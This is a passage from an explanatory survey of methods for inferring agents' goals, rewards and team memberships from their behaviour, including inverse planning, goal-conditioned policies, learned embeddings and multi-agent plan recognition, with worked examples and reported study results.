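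### Checking an inference when nobody knows the true goals

The usual check is to fit the rewards to some of the data and use them to predict the rest. Rewards that predict well can still be quite wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of Push, the non-adversarial agent trained by MAMQL scored −7.44, close to the expert's −7.23, although its inferred rewards had no correlation with the true ones.

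Held-out data from the same agents with the same habits can't expose errors that matter only with a new partner, such as mistaking A's wish for company at the canteen for a liking for the food. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that more data of this kind may not help. They study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it with a softmax policy. In some games, an observer who has seen the follower respond to only one leader policy can't reliably find a good policy for the leader, however many responses are observed.

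Predicting behaviour in a different game is a harder test, because a reward that only encodes old habits should fail it. Abels and colleagues report that models fitted in one dilemma can partly predict behaviour in the others. But the researchers transferred the decision parameters along with the preferences, so part of the success may come from capturing tendencies such as repeating the previous move.

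Researchers can also ask people what the agents seem to want. This works best for scenes that people understand intuitively, but even then people can agree on a wrong answer, as some viewers of the PHASE animations did. People who watched A jam the doorway twice might well agree that A was being obstructive.

An experimenter who can change the agents' beliefs can test their goals more directly. If the experimenter tells A that B won't stop, A will wait if it only wanted to get through, but will keep pushing ahead if it wanted to delay B.

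## How does the way goals are represented change what can be inferred?

Before inferring an agent's goal, an observer has to choose how to represent it, for example as an item on a list, a set of weights or a vector inside a neural network. This choice determines which goals the observer can infer, how much behaviour the inference requires, and whether a person can understand the result.

A simpler version of the corridor with the box shows the differences. B walks towards one end and needs the box there, while A pushes the box to the left or right end. A and the observer both know where B is heading. Over many trials, B heads left about half the time. A pushes the box left 88% of the time when B heads left, and 50% of the time when B heads right. A follows the softmax formula with $\lambda = 1$.

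### From a short list to a full table

Suppose the observer uses a list of four target conditions: A wants the box on the left, on the right, wherever B is going, or wherever B isn't going. As before, the observer assumes that A acts on its goal with probability 0.8. This list requires little data because each entry makes a definite prediction, and the result is easy to understand.

But A's behaviour doesn't fit any of the four entries. When B heads left, "box on the left" and "box where B is going" predict the same push, so A's push doesn't favour either. When B heads right, each push to the left multiplies the odds in favour of "box on the left" by 4, and each push to the right does the same for "box where B is going". A is equally likely to push either way, so the odds drift at random. After 100 occasions when B heads right, a split of 55 to 45 wouldn't be unusual, but it would give the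 observer odds of about a million to one in favour of one goal, and another 100 occasions could reverse which goal is favoured.

Weights on known features can express a mixture of motives. Let $\theta_L$ be how much more A values having the box on the left than on the right, and $\theta_B$ how much more A values having it at B's end than at the other. The two log-ratios are

$$\theta_L + \theta_B = \ln \frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2, \qquad \theta_L - \theta_B = \ln \frac{0.50}{0.50} = 0,$$

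so both weights are 1. A likes the box on the left and likes B to have it, in equal measure. The observer could work this out only because B headed both ways. If B had always headed left, the observer would know only the sum, and couldn't tell a pure helper from someone who just likes the box on the left. Features also reduce the variation in other agents' behaviour that the observer needs, as Liu and Lin's counts showed. But someone has to choose them, and if A has a motive that none of them describes, the method will attribute its effects to the features that are there.

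A full reward table avoids that choice. Here it has eight numbers for A, one for each combination of B's destination, A's push and B's step, but A's pushes still give only two equations. If B always walks towards its destination, four of the eight numbers concern events that never happen, such as B turning round. The observer therefore can't tell whether A cares about where B means to go or where B actually goes, an ambiguity that didn't arise with the feature weights.

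We can also write the mixture as A's own reward plus a social weight $\rho$ times B's reward. Suppose A's own reward is 1 for having the box on the left, and B gains $v$ from having the box. The observer can infer from A's pushes that $\rho v = 1$, so A may care a lot about a small benefit to B or a little about a large one. To tell which, the observer has to learn from B's behaviour how much B values the box, on the same scale as A's rewards. For example, if $v = 4$, then $\rho = 0.25$.

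The social weight helps predict what A will do when B's needs change. If B needs a lamp tomorrow, a positive social weight predicts that A will help with the lamp, whereas a weight on "box at B's end" gives no prediction about lamps. The prediction of help will be wrong if A's job is to take boxes to whoever needs them. If A's own reward included that motive, it would explain the same pushes with a social weight of zero.

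Two more representations come from machine learning. A goal-conditioned policy is one neural network that takes both the state and the goal as input. A learned embedding is a vector that a network computes from an agent's past behaviour. The table compares all six representations.

| Representation | Can it express A's mixed motive? | What the observer needs | What stays undetermined | Readability |
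|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of target conditions | Only if someone lists the mixture | A few actions | Goals that predict the same actions | A named goal |
| Weights on known features | Yes, with both features | Occasions on which the features come apart | How to divide credit between features that always occur together | One number per feature |
| Full reward table | Yes | Different partners and different rules | Usually most of the table | Poor: eight numbers here, thousands in larger games |
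| Own reward plus social weight | Yes | B's rewards as well as A's; ideally several groups | Whether A helps for B's sake or for reasons of its own | What A wants, and how much it cares about B |
| Goal as input to a policy | Only if the input can encode it and training covered it | Extensive training, then a few actions | Goals for which the policy acts alike | As good as that of the input |
| Learned embedding | Yes, as a pattern of behaviour | Many other agents for training, then some episodes of A | What the numbers mean | None without further work |

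### Using a policy to score goals

Engineers normally use a goal-conditioned policy to control something. They give it a state and a goal, and it returns a probability for each action. An observer can use the same network to infer a goal:

1. Take a state from the recording and the action that A took there, and keep both fixed.
2. Enter a candidate goal, and read off the probability that the network gives to A's action.
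3. Change only the goal input, and read off the new probability.
4. Repeat this for every recorded step and add up the logarithms: $S(g) = \sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_A^t \mid s^t, g)$.

Suppose B heads right and A pushes the box left. The network might give this push a probability of 0.8 when its input is "box on the left" and 0.2 when its input is "box where B is going", so the push favours the first goal by 4 to 1. This is Bayesian inverse planning with a trained network in place of the planner and $e^{S(g)}$ as the likelihood.

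Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use this method for several agents who stack blocks. Their policy also takes the candidate team as an input. They call the network's input a counterfactual observation because it combines the recorded state with a hypothetical goal. A network trained on a task for a long time may give some actions a probability of almost zero, so a single odd move could rule out the true goal. Thomas and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability. The choice of minimum matters. If it is one in a million, a single odd move counts against the true goal as much as 20 other moves count for it, when each of those 20 has probability one under the true goal and one half under its rival.

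The network can also take goals it wasn't trained on, such as a new place for the box, but how accurate its probabilities are then depends on how well it generalises. In a game, the designer also has to decide whose goals to include. If the state didn't show where B was heading, a policy with only A's goal as input could not represent a helper who adjusts to B's goal. The network would need B's goal as an input too, and the observer would have to compare pairs of goals.

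### A separate model for each goal

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) introduces GRAQL, a method for single agents that trains a separate model for every candidate goal. Each model is a table of action values, learned by trial and error with a reward of 100 for reaching that goal and nothing otherwise. The observer then checks which table best matches the recorded actions.

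All the training happens before the observer starts watching, so recognition is fast. But adding a goal means training another table, and the tables share nothing, so each one has to learn how pushing a box works. A goal-conditioned network can learn this once for all goals.

Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL on three kinds of puzzle with four candidate goals each. Their most reliable measure turns each table into a policy and compares it with the observed actions. When they hid different fractions of the steps, its average F-scores were 0.94, 0.90 and 0.88 (1 is perfect), against 0.67, 0.56 and 0.75 for an established method that runs a planner during recognition. But when the agent in the block-stacking puzzle made some wrong moves and the observer saw only half of its steps, its F-score fell to 0.40. Another measure, MaxUtil, scored 0.90 on the same problems.

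MaxUtil adds up the values of the observed actions under each goal, which can favour whichever goal is closer. Suppose each push moves the box by one place, and the box starts one place from the left end and five from the right. Agent A pushes it right. With a discount factor of 0.9, as in GRAQL, that push is worth 81 to an agent who wants the box on the left and will have to push it back, and 66 to one who wants it on the right. The summed values still favour "left" after two pushes to the right, tie after three, and favour "right" only after the fourth. Comparing each push with its alternative under the same goal favours "right" from the first push. The candidate goals were deliberately chosen to be close together, which probably kept this bias small.

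They also argue that an observer can recognise an agent's goal without recovering its reward. This is true of GRAQL because the list already supplies a reward for every goal. An observer trying to find A's two weights of 1 would still have to infer a reward.

GRAQL's tables describe how to reach a goal efficiently, but they don't capture a person's habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Walking east is equally efficient for both, so it doesn't help an observer who assumes only efficiency to tell which one the person is heading for. But if the observer knows that this person always goes to the shop through a park to the north, walking east suggests that they are going to work.

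GRAIL also trains one policy per goal, but from recordings of agents pursuing that goal, so the policies include the agents' habits. In a grid world where the agents systematically preferred certain routes, GRAIL recognised goals almost perfectly, while GRAQL's F-score was only 0.3 to 0.5. However, GRAIL needs training recordings labelled with the agent's goal. Its policies also don't separate habits from goals, so they may still predict a walk through a park after the park closes.

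### Learned embeddings

An observer can't learn an agent's habits, skill or false beliefs from a goal label. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a network called ToMnet that can capture these characteristics without being given a list of them. They trained it on many simulated agents in small grid worlds. For each new agent, ToMnet summarises a small sample of behaviour as a vector and uses the vector to predict what the agent will do next.

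In *Machine Theory of Mind*, the network, ToMnet, stores what it learns about agents in general in its weights and what it learns about one agent in an embedding. ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally–Anne test, in which an observer has to predict that someone will look for an object where they left it, even though somebody else has since moved it.

Given enough of A's past pushes, an embedding could encode the pattern of 88% and 50% without anyone having thought of a mixed motive. But the vector doesn't say why A pushes as it does. Its individual numbers don't have a fixed meaning either. If the next layer of the network multiplies the embedding $e$ by a matrix $W$, then for any invertible matrix $R$,

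$$W e = (W R^{-1})(R e),$$

so a network with different numbers in its embedding can make exactly the same predictions. Unlimited data on A's behaviour would not show which number stands for helping B, or whether any of them does.

*ToMCAT* (2025) applies the idea to teams. Its network computes an embedding from each past episode with the same teammates, then averages the embeddings to characterise how those teammates tend to behave. Averaging lets the network use any number of episodes, but it gives old episodes the same weight as new ones, even if A used to hinder B and now helps.

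### Separating beliefs from desires

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the embedding with quantities that people can read. Simulated pedestrians walk around a map with 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat. Each has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed. The model has to predict where the pedestrian is going.

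One part of the network estimates the pedestrian's preferences from ten earlier walks. Another compares these earlier walks with five recent ones to estimate which places the pedestrian believes are open. Someone who has stopped going to a café they used to visit regularly may think it has closed. The final part predicts the destination from the estimated preferences, the estimated beliefs and an embedding of the current walk. It has no other access to the earlier walks, so a user can change a belief or a preference and see how the prediction changes.

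The table shows how often each method's first choice was correct, on new walks by pedestrians from the training set.

| Method | Half the path | Full path |
|---|---|---|
| Current walk only | 28.0% | 44.4% |
| Current and past walks | 31.5% | 45.8% |
| Same, also trained to predict beliefs and desires | 31.5% | 47.9% |
| Structured model | 36.3% | 55.6% |
| Bayesian planner that knows how the pedestrians walk | 34.8% | 93.1% |

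The most useful comparison for the structured model is the network in the third row, which had the same training labels but a destination predictor that could use the full embeddings of past walks. Doering and colleagues' restriction therefore seems to have improved accuracy, perhaps by preventing the model from relying on accidental details. Halfway along the path, though, the structured model's lead over the network in the second row was not statistically significant.

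The full-path scores are strange, because a full path ends at the destination. The networks average over all the steps of a walk, which dilutes the last one. The structured model did better with 90% of the path (58.5%) than with all of it, so its full-path result partly measures how well the network processes a path. The Bayesian planner doesn't have this problem, and it also benefits from the correct assumption that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route.

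The model was about as accurate without its belief estimates. Marking the true destination as closed at the halfway point lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 percentage points, or 2.4 for pedestrians outside the training set. Changing preferences had a much larger effect. Replacing them with an exclusive preference for another category raised that category's probability by 34 points on average. A label such as "believes the café is closed" therefore makes part of the model readable, but that part may still be inaccurate or have little effect on the prediction.

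Doering and colleagues trained their model on the true beliefs and desires, which the simulator supplied, and they don't claim that behaviour alone identifies them. The simulator also kept preferences fixed, so a pedestrian who stopped visiting the café could not have tired of it. With real people, the model would need some other way to tell whether they had tired of the café or stopped going for another reason.

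The pedestrians also walk alone. In the corridor, A's push depends on what A thinks B wants and on how much A cares, and the model represents neither. Adding them would require training data in which their true values are known.

### Describing a goal by its distances

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, worked on a question about control: what should a goal-conditioned policy receive as its goal input? They propose describing a goal by how long an agent would take to reach it from every state:

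$$\varphi(g) = \left[d(s_1, g),\, d(s_2, g),\, \dots,\, d(s_K, g)\right].$$

In a corridor with seven positions where each push moves the box by one, "box at the left end" becomes (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) and "box at the right end" becomes (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0).

Park and colleagues prove that this description contains enough information to choose the best action for reaching the goal and that it leaves out irrelevant noise. If a light in the corridor flickers by itself, "box on the left, light on" and "box on the left, light off" have the same description, provided the agent counts as having arrived in either case. An observer loses no useful information, because an agent can pursue both goals with the same actions. Listing every distance is impossible in large environments, so the researchers train a network to approximate the distances and use its internal encoding of the goal as the description.

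However, Park and colleagues' theory treats a goal as a state to reach in an environment without other agents. In a Markov game, the distances that describe a goal depend on what the other agents do. If B pushes back, the box takes longer to reach the left end, so the description of A's goal changes even though the goal doesn't. A goal such as "wherever B is going" also doesn't fit the theory, because it isn't a single state.

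In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested how much the quality of such descriptions matters for control. They used simulated mazes, where they could compute the true distances, and changed the goal input while keeping the learning algorithm the same. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, the policy reached its goal 32.2% of the time with the learned description and 30.0% with exact distances. It succeeded 31.9% of the time with random numbers that identified the goal's location but contained no information about distances.

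Adding the same kind of random code to the robot's current state instead, to mark its position, raised success by about 40 points. A more practical encoding of the robot's coordinates raised it from 32% to 84%. With that encoding, the learned goal description did help, by 13 points over raw goal coordinates. The experiments covered only navigation from numerical states, and the gains didn't carry over to tasks where a robot handles objects.

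Other work on control still finds large gains from better representations. Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026), in *MSPR*, train the codes for states and goals together to predict what happens next. They report an average success rate of 67% on twelve tasks with numerical states, 20 points higher than a method based on dual goal representations. Their method changes the state code, the goal code and the learning algorithm at once, so the result doesn't contradict Sakib and colleagues' finding about goal codes alone.

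None of these three studies includes an observer. A control test measures whether a policy acts well when it is told the goal, whereas inference depends on how much more probable the recorded action is under one goal than under another. A policy can do well at one and badly at the other. Amado and colleagues stopped training GRAQL's tables so early that the tables were poor at reaching their goals, but GRAQL still recognised goals accurately. Conversely, an observer using a policy that reaches every goal by the fastest route would misread the person who walks through the park.

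The random codes may also work less well for inference than for control. They distinguish known goals from one another, which may be enough for an observer with a fixed list of goals. But unlike distances, a random code for a new goal gives no information about how an agent would pursue it. Sakib and colleagues' results don't show how much that information would help an observer.

A common method of training control policies could make goal inference less accurate. To get more examples, researchers often relabel a recording as if the agent had been trying to reach the state where it ended up. This works well for control because the recording does show a way to reach that state. But if A tried to keep the box from B and failed, the relabelled recording would be an example of A delivering the box to B. An observer who used a policy trained this way to infer goals could mistake an outcome the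 agent didn't intend for its goal.

### When the true goal is missing

A narrow representation gives a definite answer partly because it excludes other possible goals. If the true goal is among those excluded, the observer may see no sign that the answer is wrong.

Suppose the box blocks a fire exit in the middle of the corridor, and A only wants to clear the exit. A always comes in from the right and pushes the box to the left. The observer uses the four-item list and watches ten occasions, with B heading each way on five of them. The posterior probability that A wants the box on the left is 99.8%. Checking how well this goal fits doesn't expose the mistake, because every push had a probability of 0.8 under that goal. But if A comes in from the left one day, it will push the box right.

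A reward table that includes A's position could represent the goal of clearing the exit. That goal and a preference for the left would explain the ten pushes equally well, so the observer would remain undecided until A came in from the other side. The list produced 99.8% from the same pushes because it didn't include the goal of clearing the exit.

An observer can keep the list and add an entry for "something else". The observer could define this entry as A pushing left with an unknown probability for each of B's destinations, and treat all values of each probability as equally likely at the start. This works well for the A with mixed motives. Suppose B heads each way 100 times, and A pushes left 88 times when B heads left and 55 times when B heads the other way. "Something else" is then favoured over the best of the four original entries by about 760,000 to 1. The observer learns that the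 original list is inadequate, but not what is missing from it.

The extra entry helps little when A wants to clear the exit. After the ten pushes, "box on the left" is still favoured over "something else" by about 4 to 1, because it makes a more definite prediction that has been right every time. More pushes from the same side would shrink this lead, and after 24 of them "something else" would be ahead. That would happen only because A pushes left every time instead of 80% of the time, and an A with a strong liking for the left would do the same. To tell whether A wants to clear the exit or just likes the left, the observer would need to see A come in from the left.

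## How can an observer tell who is working with whom, and towards what?

With two agents, the observer only has to work out whether each is helping, hindering or ignoring the other. Three or more agents can also form teams, and some may cooperate to compete better against the rest.

An observer has to work out the teams and the goals together. Suppose a stag and a hare are to the east of two hunters, A and B, and another hare is to the west. Catching the stag takes both hunters. The observer thinks A and B are equally likely to be hunting the stag as a team or hunting hares separately. If they are hunting separately, each is equally likely to want either hare. A hunter steps towards its target with probability 0.9.

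A steps east, which raises the probability that A is after the stag to 0.64. If B then steps east too, that probability rises to 0.76. If B steps west instead, it falls to 0.26, although A has done nothing new. The evidence about A's goal therefore depends on whether A has a partner, and the evidence for a partnership depends on the goals. If the only prey to the east were a hare, the same two steps east would suggest that A and B were rivals.

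Similar movement is an unreliable sign of a team. *SIGMAS* (2026) infers the groups in a swarm from past movements alone and also predicts future movements. This may work for swarms, but it can't distinguish partners from rivals chasing the same hare. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) points out that AI agents may behave alike without forming a coalition, so it looks for coalitions in their internal representations, which an observer who has only trajectories can't do.

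### How many hypotheses there are

A complete hypothesis divides the agents into teams and gives each team a goal. Such a division is called a partition, and it may include teams of one. The table shows how quickly the number of hypotheses grows when each team could have any of ten goals.

| Agents | Partitions | Complete hypotheses | Team–goal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 110 | 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,310 | 70 |
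| 4 | 15 | 16,710 | 150 |
| 6 | 203 | 3,243,110 | 630 |
| 10 | 115,975 | 216 billion | 10,230 |

The last column counts every possible team with every possible goal, regardless of what the other agents are doing. It grows much more slowly because the same team appears in many partitions but is counted only once with each goal. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* (Argenta and Doyle, 2016) uses this to reduce the number of plans its program has to compute. This shortcut requires each team to act independently of the others.

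The observer still has to combine the pairs so that every agent belongs to exactly one team. In *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010) studied an observer with a library of team plans and a record of what each agent did at each step. The observer looks for the most valuable set of plans that accounts for every recorded action exactly once. With one agent and a library that spells out every plan in full, the observer can find this set quickly. With many agents the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof shows that the problem includes exact cover, the hard problem of choosing groups from a list so that everybody is in exactly one chosen group. Plan recognition remains NP-complete even if every plan in the library is for a team of three.

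The difficulty comes from the number of agents. *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) proves that for any fixed number of agents, the running time is polynomial in the size of the plan library and the recording. If the number of agents can grow, the problem is NP-complete even for a recording of one step. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2011), gives a fast method for teams of at most two that stay the same throughout. When agents can change teams, the problem is NP-complete even if the social ties between them form a simple chain.

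### Building teams out of plans

An observer also needs to predict how a team would act. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, do this with what they call Composable Team Hierarchies, which combine three operations on a Markov game:

- **Replace** fixes some agents' policies and makes their behaviour part of the environment, which leaves a game with fewer players.
- **Best response** finds the best policy for a single remaining player.
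- **Joint planning** treats a group $J$ as if one planner controlled all its members and maximised the sum of their rewards. Each member then plays its part in the plan.

The value of a joint action to the imaginary planner is

$$Q^J(s, a_J) = r_J(s, a_J) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_J)\, V^J(s'),$$

where $r_J$ is the members' expected rewards added together and $V^J(s')$ is the value of the team's best joint action in the next state.

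The operations can be nested because each one's output can serve as another's input. Suppose A thinks that B and C are working together against it. To compute A's policy, the observer does the following:

1. Start with a simple base policy for A, such as moving at random.
2. Replace A with this policy, which leaves a game between B and C.
3. Apply joint planning to that game to get a plan for B and C as a team.
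4. Go back to the original game, replace B and C with their team plan, and find A's best response.

Other combinations of joint planning and best response describe other relations among the agents. Joint planning on the whole game puts all three agents on one team. Repeated best responses give level-$k$ reasoning, in which nobody cooperates. A can also best respond to C when C is about to betray the team of three.

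The observer infers the relations by computing an agent's action values under each hierarchy, converting them to probabilities with softmax, and applying Bayes' rule. It does this separately for each agent, so it can find that A is planning as B's teammate while B is planning alone. In this model the observer already knows the rewards. It infers who is cooperating, then uses their plan to identify which prey they are after.

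Shum and colleagues tested the model on nine short scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. The hares stay put, while the stags move away from nearby hunters. A hare is worth 1 point to whoever catches it, and a stag is worth 20 points, split between the hunters who corner it. At three moments in each scene, 37 people rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The model's probabilities correlated with the average ratings at 0.90. A version that used only the most likely hierarchy had a correlation of 0.86 and larger errors, because it couldn't reflect people's uncertainty.

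A single step often revealed a team, and could also overturn an earlier judgement. In one scene, B and C seemed about to corner a stag, but C went for a hare instead, and both people and the model stopped classifying them as a team. In another scene, people identified a team sooner than the model did. Shum and colleagues suggest that people expect cooperation from the start, whereas the model gave every hierarchy the same prior. Raising the prior for cooperation brought the model's judgements closer to people's.

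People also predicted each hunter's next move. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.74, compared with 0.38 for a level-$k$ model without joint planning. The ratings of cooperation are harder to interpret, because hunters have to converge on a stag to catch it. A simple rule based on who was approaching whom might have predicted the ratings well, but Shum and colleagues didn't test one. They argue that the varied layouts make such a rule less likely to succeed, but they also propose future tests in which teammates don't need to meet, such as when one opens a door for another.

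### Scoring each team separately

The hierarchies take much more computation as the number of agents grows. Thomas and colleagues infer goals as well as teams, and keep this larger search manageable by assuming that each team can be scored without regard to the other teams' goals. Their method, multi-agent goal recognition with branch-and-bound (MAGR-BB), uses branch-and-bound search, which discards whole groups of candidates once it is clear that none of them can be the best.

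The scores come from the trained policy described earlier, which takes as inputs a candidate team and goal, along with the actions that some of the teammates chose at the same step. Suppose agent 1 clears block $b$ while agent 2 is holding block $a$. To test whether these two are a team putting $a$ on $b$, the observer marks both as teammates and includes agent 1's action when calculating the probability of agent 2's action. To test whether agent 2 is working with agent 3 instead, the observer changes the team and leaves out agent 1's action.

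The score of team $T$ with goal $g$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its members' actions:

$$S(T, g) = \sum_t \sum_{i \in T} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i^t \mid s^t, T, g, c_i^t),$$

where $c_i^t$ stands for the teammates' actions at that step. If the recording ends with a team's goal unachieved, the method subtracts a further 2 from that team's score. The score of a complete hypothesis is the sum over its teams. The best score that a partition $P$ can reach is therefore

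$$U(P) = \sum_{T \in P} \max_g S(T, g),$$

which the observer can calculate by taking the best goal for each team, without going through the combinations.

Suppose four agents form two pairs, each pair has one of three goals, and the observer wants the three best hypotheses. The agents can be paired in three ways, and each pairing allows nine combinations of goals, so there are 27 complete hypotheses.

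| Partition | First pair's scores | Second pair's scores | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | −3, −7, −9 | −4, −6, −10 | −7 |
| AD and BC | −5, −8, −12 | −5, −11, −13 | −10 |
| AC and BD | −6, −8, −11 | −7, −9, −12 | −13 |

The observer starts with AB and CD, whose three best combinations score −7, −9 and −11. Any other hypothesis must now beat −11 to get onto the list. AD and BC have an upper bound of −10, so the observer builds their best combination, which replaces the one at −11. Their next best would score only −13, so the observer stops. AC and BD can't do better than −13, so the observer discards all nine of their combinations without building any. The observer has built four of the 27 hypotheses.

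More actions can never raise the scores, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. At the next step, −13 is therefore still an upper bound for AC and BD. If the third hypothesis on the updated list scores, say, −12, the observer can skip this partition without running the network on its members' latest actions.

### Agreement and accuracy in Blocksworld

Thomas and colleagues tested MAGR-BB on Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks. Two hidden teams of two agents each build a tower of two to four blocks from their own set of seven, so each team has 1,092 possible towers. The four agents can form two pairs in three ways, and either pair can be using either set of blocks, which makes six partitions. An exhaustive search therefore considers $6 \times 1{,}092^2 = 7{,}154{,}784$ complete hypotheses at every step.

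MAGR-BB kept a list of the ten best hypotheses and built only those ten at the final step. The whole run was 2.43 to 2.91 times faster than exhaustive search. The speed-up is much smaller than the reduction in hypotheses because building a hypothesis only means adding two numbers. Running the network to get those numbers takes longer, and MAGR-BB avoided only 39% to about half of the score updates.

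MAGR-BB always ranked the same hypothesis first as exhaustive search did, and it finished with the same ten hypotheses. Thomas and colleagues also prove that the pruning can't discard a hypothesis that belongs on the list. The agreement with exhaustive search shows that pruning works, but both searches use the same scores, so if the scores favour a wrong hypothesis, both searches will too.

An inference counted as accurate if the top hypothesis matched the true teams and goals, which it did by the end of every recording. The table shows how many steps this took on average as the researchers made the agents act at random more often.

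| Chance of random actions at a step | Teams correct after | Teams and goals correct after | Length of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 steps | 6.4 steps | 7.0 steps |
| 5% | 1.6 steps | 6.4 steps | 7.0 steps |
| 10% | 1.6 steps | 6.8 steps | 7.4 steps |
| 20% | 1.6 steps | 7.2 steps | 8.4 steps |

The method usually found the right goals only when the towers were nearly finished, and by then an observer could almost have identified the goals by looking at the blocks. For most of each recording, MAGR-BB and exhaustive search returned the same hypothesis, which was at least partly wrong. The teams were probably easy to identify because each team had its own blocks, so an agent revealed its team by touching one. The benchmark also had only five recordings at each noise level, and Thomas and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

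### When one team wants to stop another

Adding up separate scores works only if each team's score doesn't depend on the other teams' goals. Thomas and colleagues call such a score non-competitive.

Suppose A and B are building either a red tower or a blue one, and C and D want to stop them. C takes a red block, which might have probability 0.8 if A and B want the red tower and 0.2 if they want the blue one. The score for "C and D want to stop A and B" is then −0.22 if the tower is red and −1.61 if it is blue, so the observer can't store a single number for it. With 1,092 possible goals per team, the observer might need about 1.2 million scores for each partition, one for each pair of goals, instead of 2,184. That would remove most of the savings from scoring each team's goals separately.

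The observer could instead assume that C and D have a goal of their own, such as keeping the red blocks. That would explain C's action without involving A and B, but the observer would then wrongly predict that C and D will continue taking red blocks after A and B switch to blue.

The condition is about scores, so teams could share blocks, although they had separate ones in the test. The policy takes the current state as input, so C and D could respond to a half-built red tower under a non-competitive score. But if they take the red blocks before the tower is begun because they know what A and B are planning, the score would have to include A and B's goal.

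Argenta and Doyle's method has the same limitation. It compares the cost of a team's plan for a goal with and without the actions observed so far, and rejects the team–goal pair if those actions raise that cost. An agent that takes a detour because a rival is in the way would therefore seem to be pursuing a different goal. Argenta and Doyle acknowledge that their assumptions exclude competitive settings, which matter in many applications. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (P-Maprap)* (Argenta and Doyle, 2017) ranks the explanations instead of rejecting them, so the true one can remain a candidate after a detour. But they still assume that teams don't interfere with each other, because otherwise the program couldn't reuse one team's results in several complete hypotheses.

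Composable Team Hierarchies can represent B and C planning together against A, because their joint plan can take A's behaviour into account. But B and C still maximise only their own rewards, so they will get in A's way only if they gain from it. Shum and colleagues note that dislike and punishment don't fit easily into their model. An observer could add a negative social weight, as in the models of helping and hindering, but would then have to infer the teams' goals jointly.

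### Pairs that act as one

An observer can know that two people are acting together without knowing what their relationship is. Colleagues, for example, may care a great deal about each other's success and still be on formal terms. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* treats a pair as a single agent that chooses joint actions. This agent is much like the imaginary planner in Shum and colleagues' model. The paper uses the joint actions to infer how close the two people are.

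The pair's utility for a joint action $a$ is

$$U(a) = w_1 D\, \text{goal}(a) - w_2\, \text{effort}(a) - w_3\, \text{risk}(a)\,(1 - I)^{\kappa}.$$

$D$ is how much they want the outcome, and $\text{goal}(a)$ is how far the action achieves it. The last term is discomfort, where $\text{risk}(a)$ measures how much the action exposes the two people to each other, for example through saliva, touch or personal information. $I$ is their intimacy, from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest, and $\kappa$ determines how discomfort falls as intimacy rises. The pair chooses an action by the softmax formula.

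Suppose two hungry people can bite from the same burrito, fetch a knife and cut it in half, or leave. Let all three weights be 3 and $D = 1$. Biting takes no effort but has a risk of 1. Using the knife has no risk but takes an effort of 0.2 if the knife is nearby and 1 if far away.

| | Intimate pair bites | Formal pair bites | Odds in favour of intimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife nearby | 0.63 | 0.08 | 8 to 1 |
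| Knife far away | 0.91 | 0.33 | 2.7 to 1 |

Biting from the same burrito is weaker evidence of intimacy when the knife is far away, because convenience also explains it.

The researchers tested such predictions in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 people in the United States. Participants read short stories about two people and rated what they believed before and after learning what the pair did. In some experiments, participants knew the pair's relationship and inferred how much the pair wanted the food, and in others they did the reverse. In four of the six, they also inferred the physical situation, such as whether a knife was within reach. Two experiments replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a sleeping bag or discussing salaries.

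People's judgements followed the pattern in the burrito example. They took risky sharing as evidence of intimacy, but as weaker evidence when the pair badly wanted the food or the safer option took more effort. If they knew the relationship was formal, they took sharing as stronger evidence that the pair wanted the food.

In each of the three studies, the model's predictions for held-out stories, averaged by condition, correlated at about 0.99 with people's average changes in belief. The model also predicted the other stories well (0.98) when its weights were fitted to the food stories. A version without discomfort couldn't infer the relationship at all. A version with only discomfort correctly predicted whether people would infer more or less intimacy, but not how this depended on desire and effort.

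These very high correlations are partly due to the averaging, which removes differences between stories and between people. The researchers also changed the model after looking at its errors, to give more weight, in some judgements, to the alternatives most relevant to the question. A language model, Llama 3.3, supplied the alternative actions and rated their effort and risk. This meant the researchers didn't have to list the actions by hand, but it may tie the results to Western norms.

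As in the help-or-hinder study, the researchers compared the model with people's judgements, since the couples in the stories are fictional and there is no true answer to check against. The model also gives both people a single utility function, which assumes that both are willing. It can't represent one of them sharing the burrito reluctantly, and may infer from the sharing that they are close.

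## What changes when the observer is one of the players?

In the canteen example, an outside observer couldn't tell whether A wanted B's company or liked the food as long as B went on half of the days. But B can find out by changing its own habits. If B goes every day and A knows this, A will come on 83% of days if it wants company, but still on 40% if it likes the food. After ten days, B would typically have odds of about 50 to 1 or better in favour of the right explanation.

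A player can choose actions that reveal what the others want, whereas an outsider has to wait for circumstances to change. But a player's actions also influence the behaviour it is trying to explain. If A gives way at the doorway because B always pushes through, B will see A wait often, though A may wait less often for other people.

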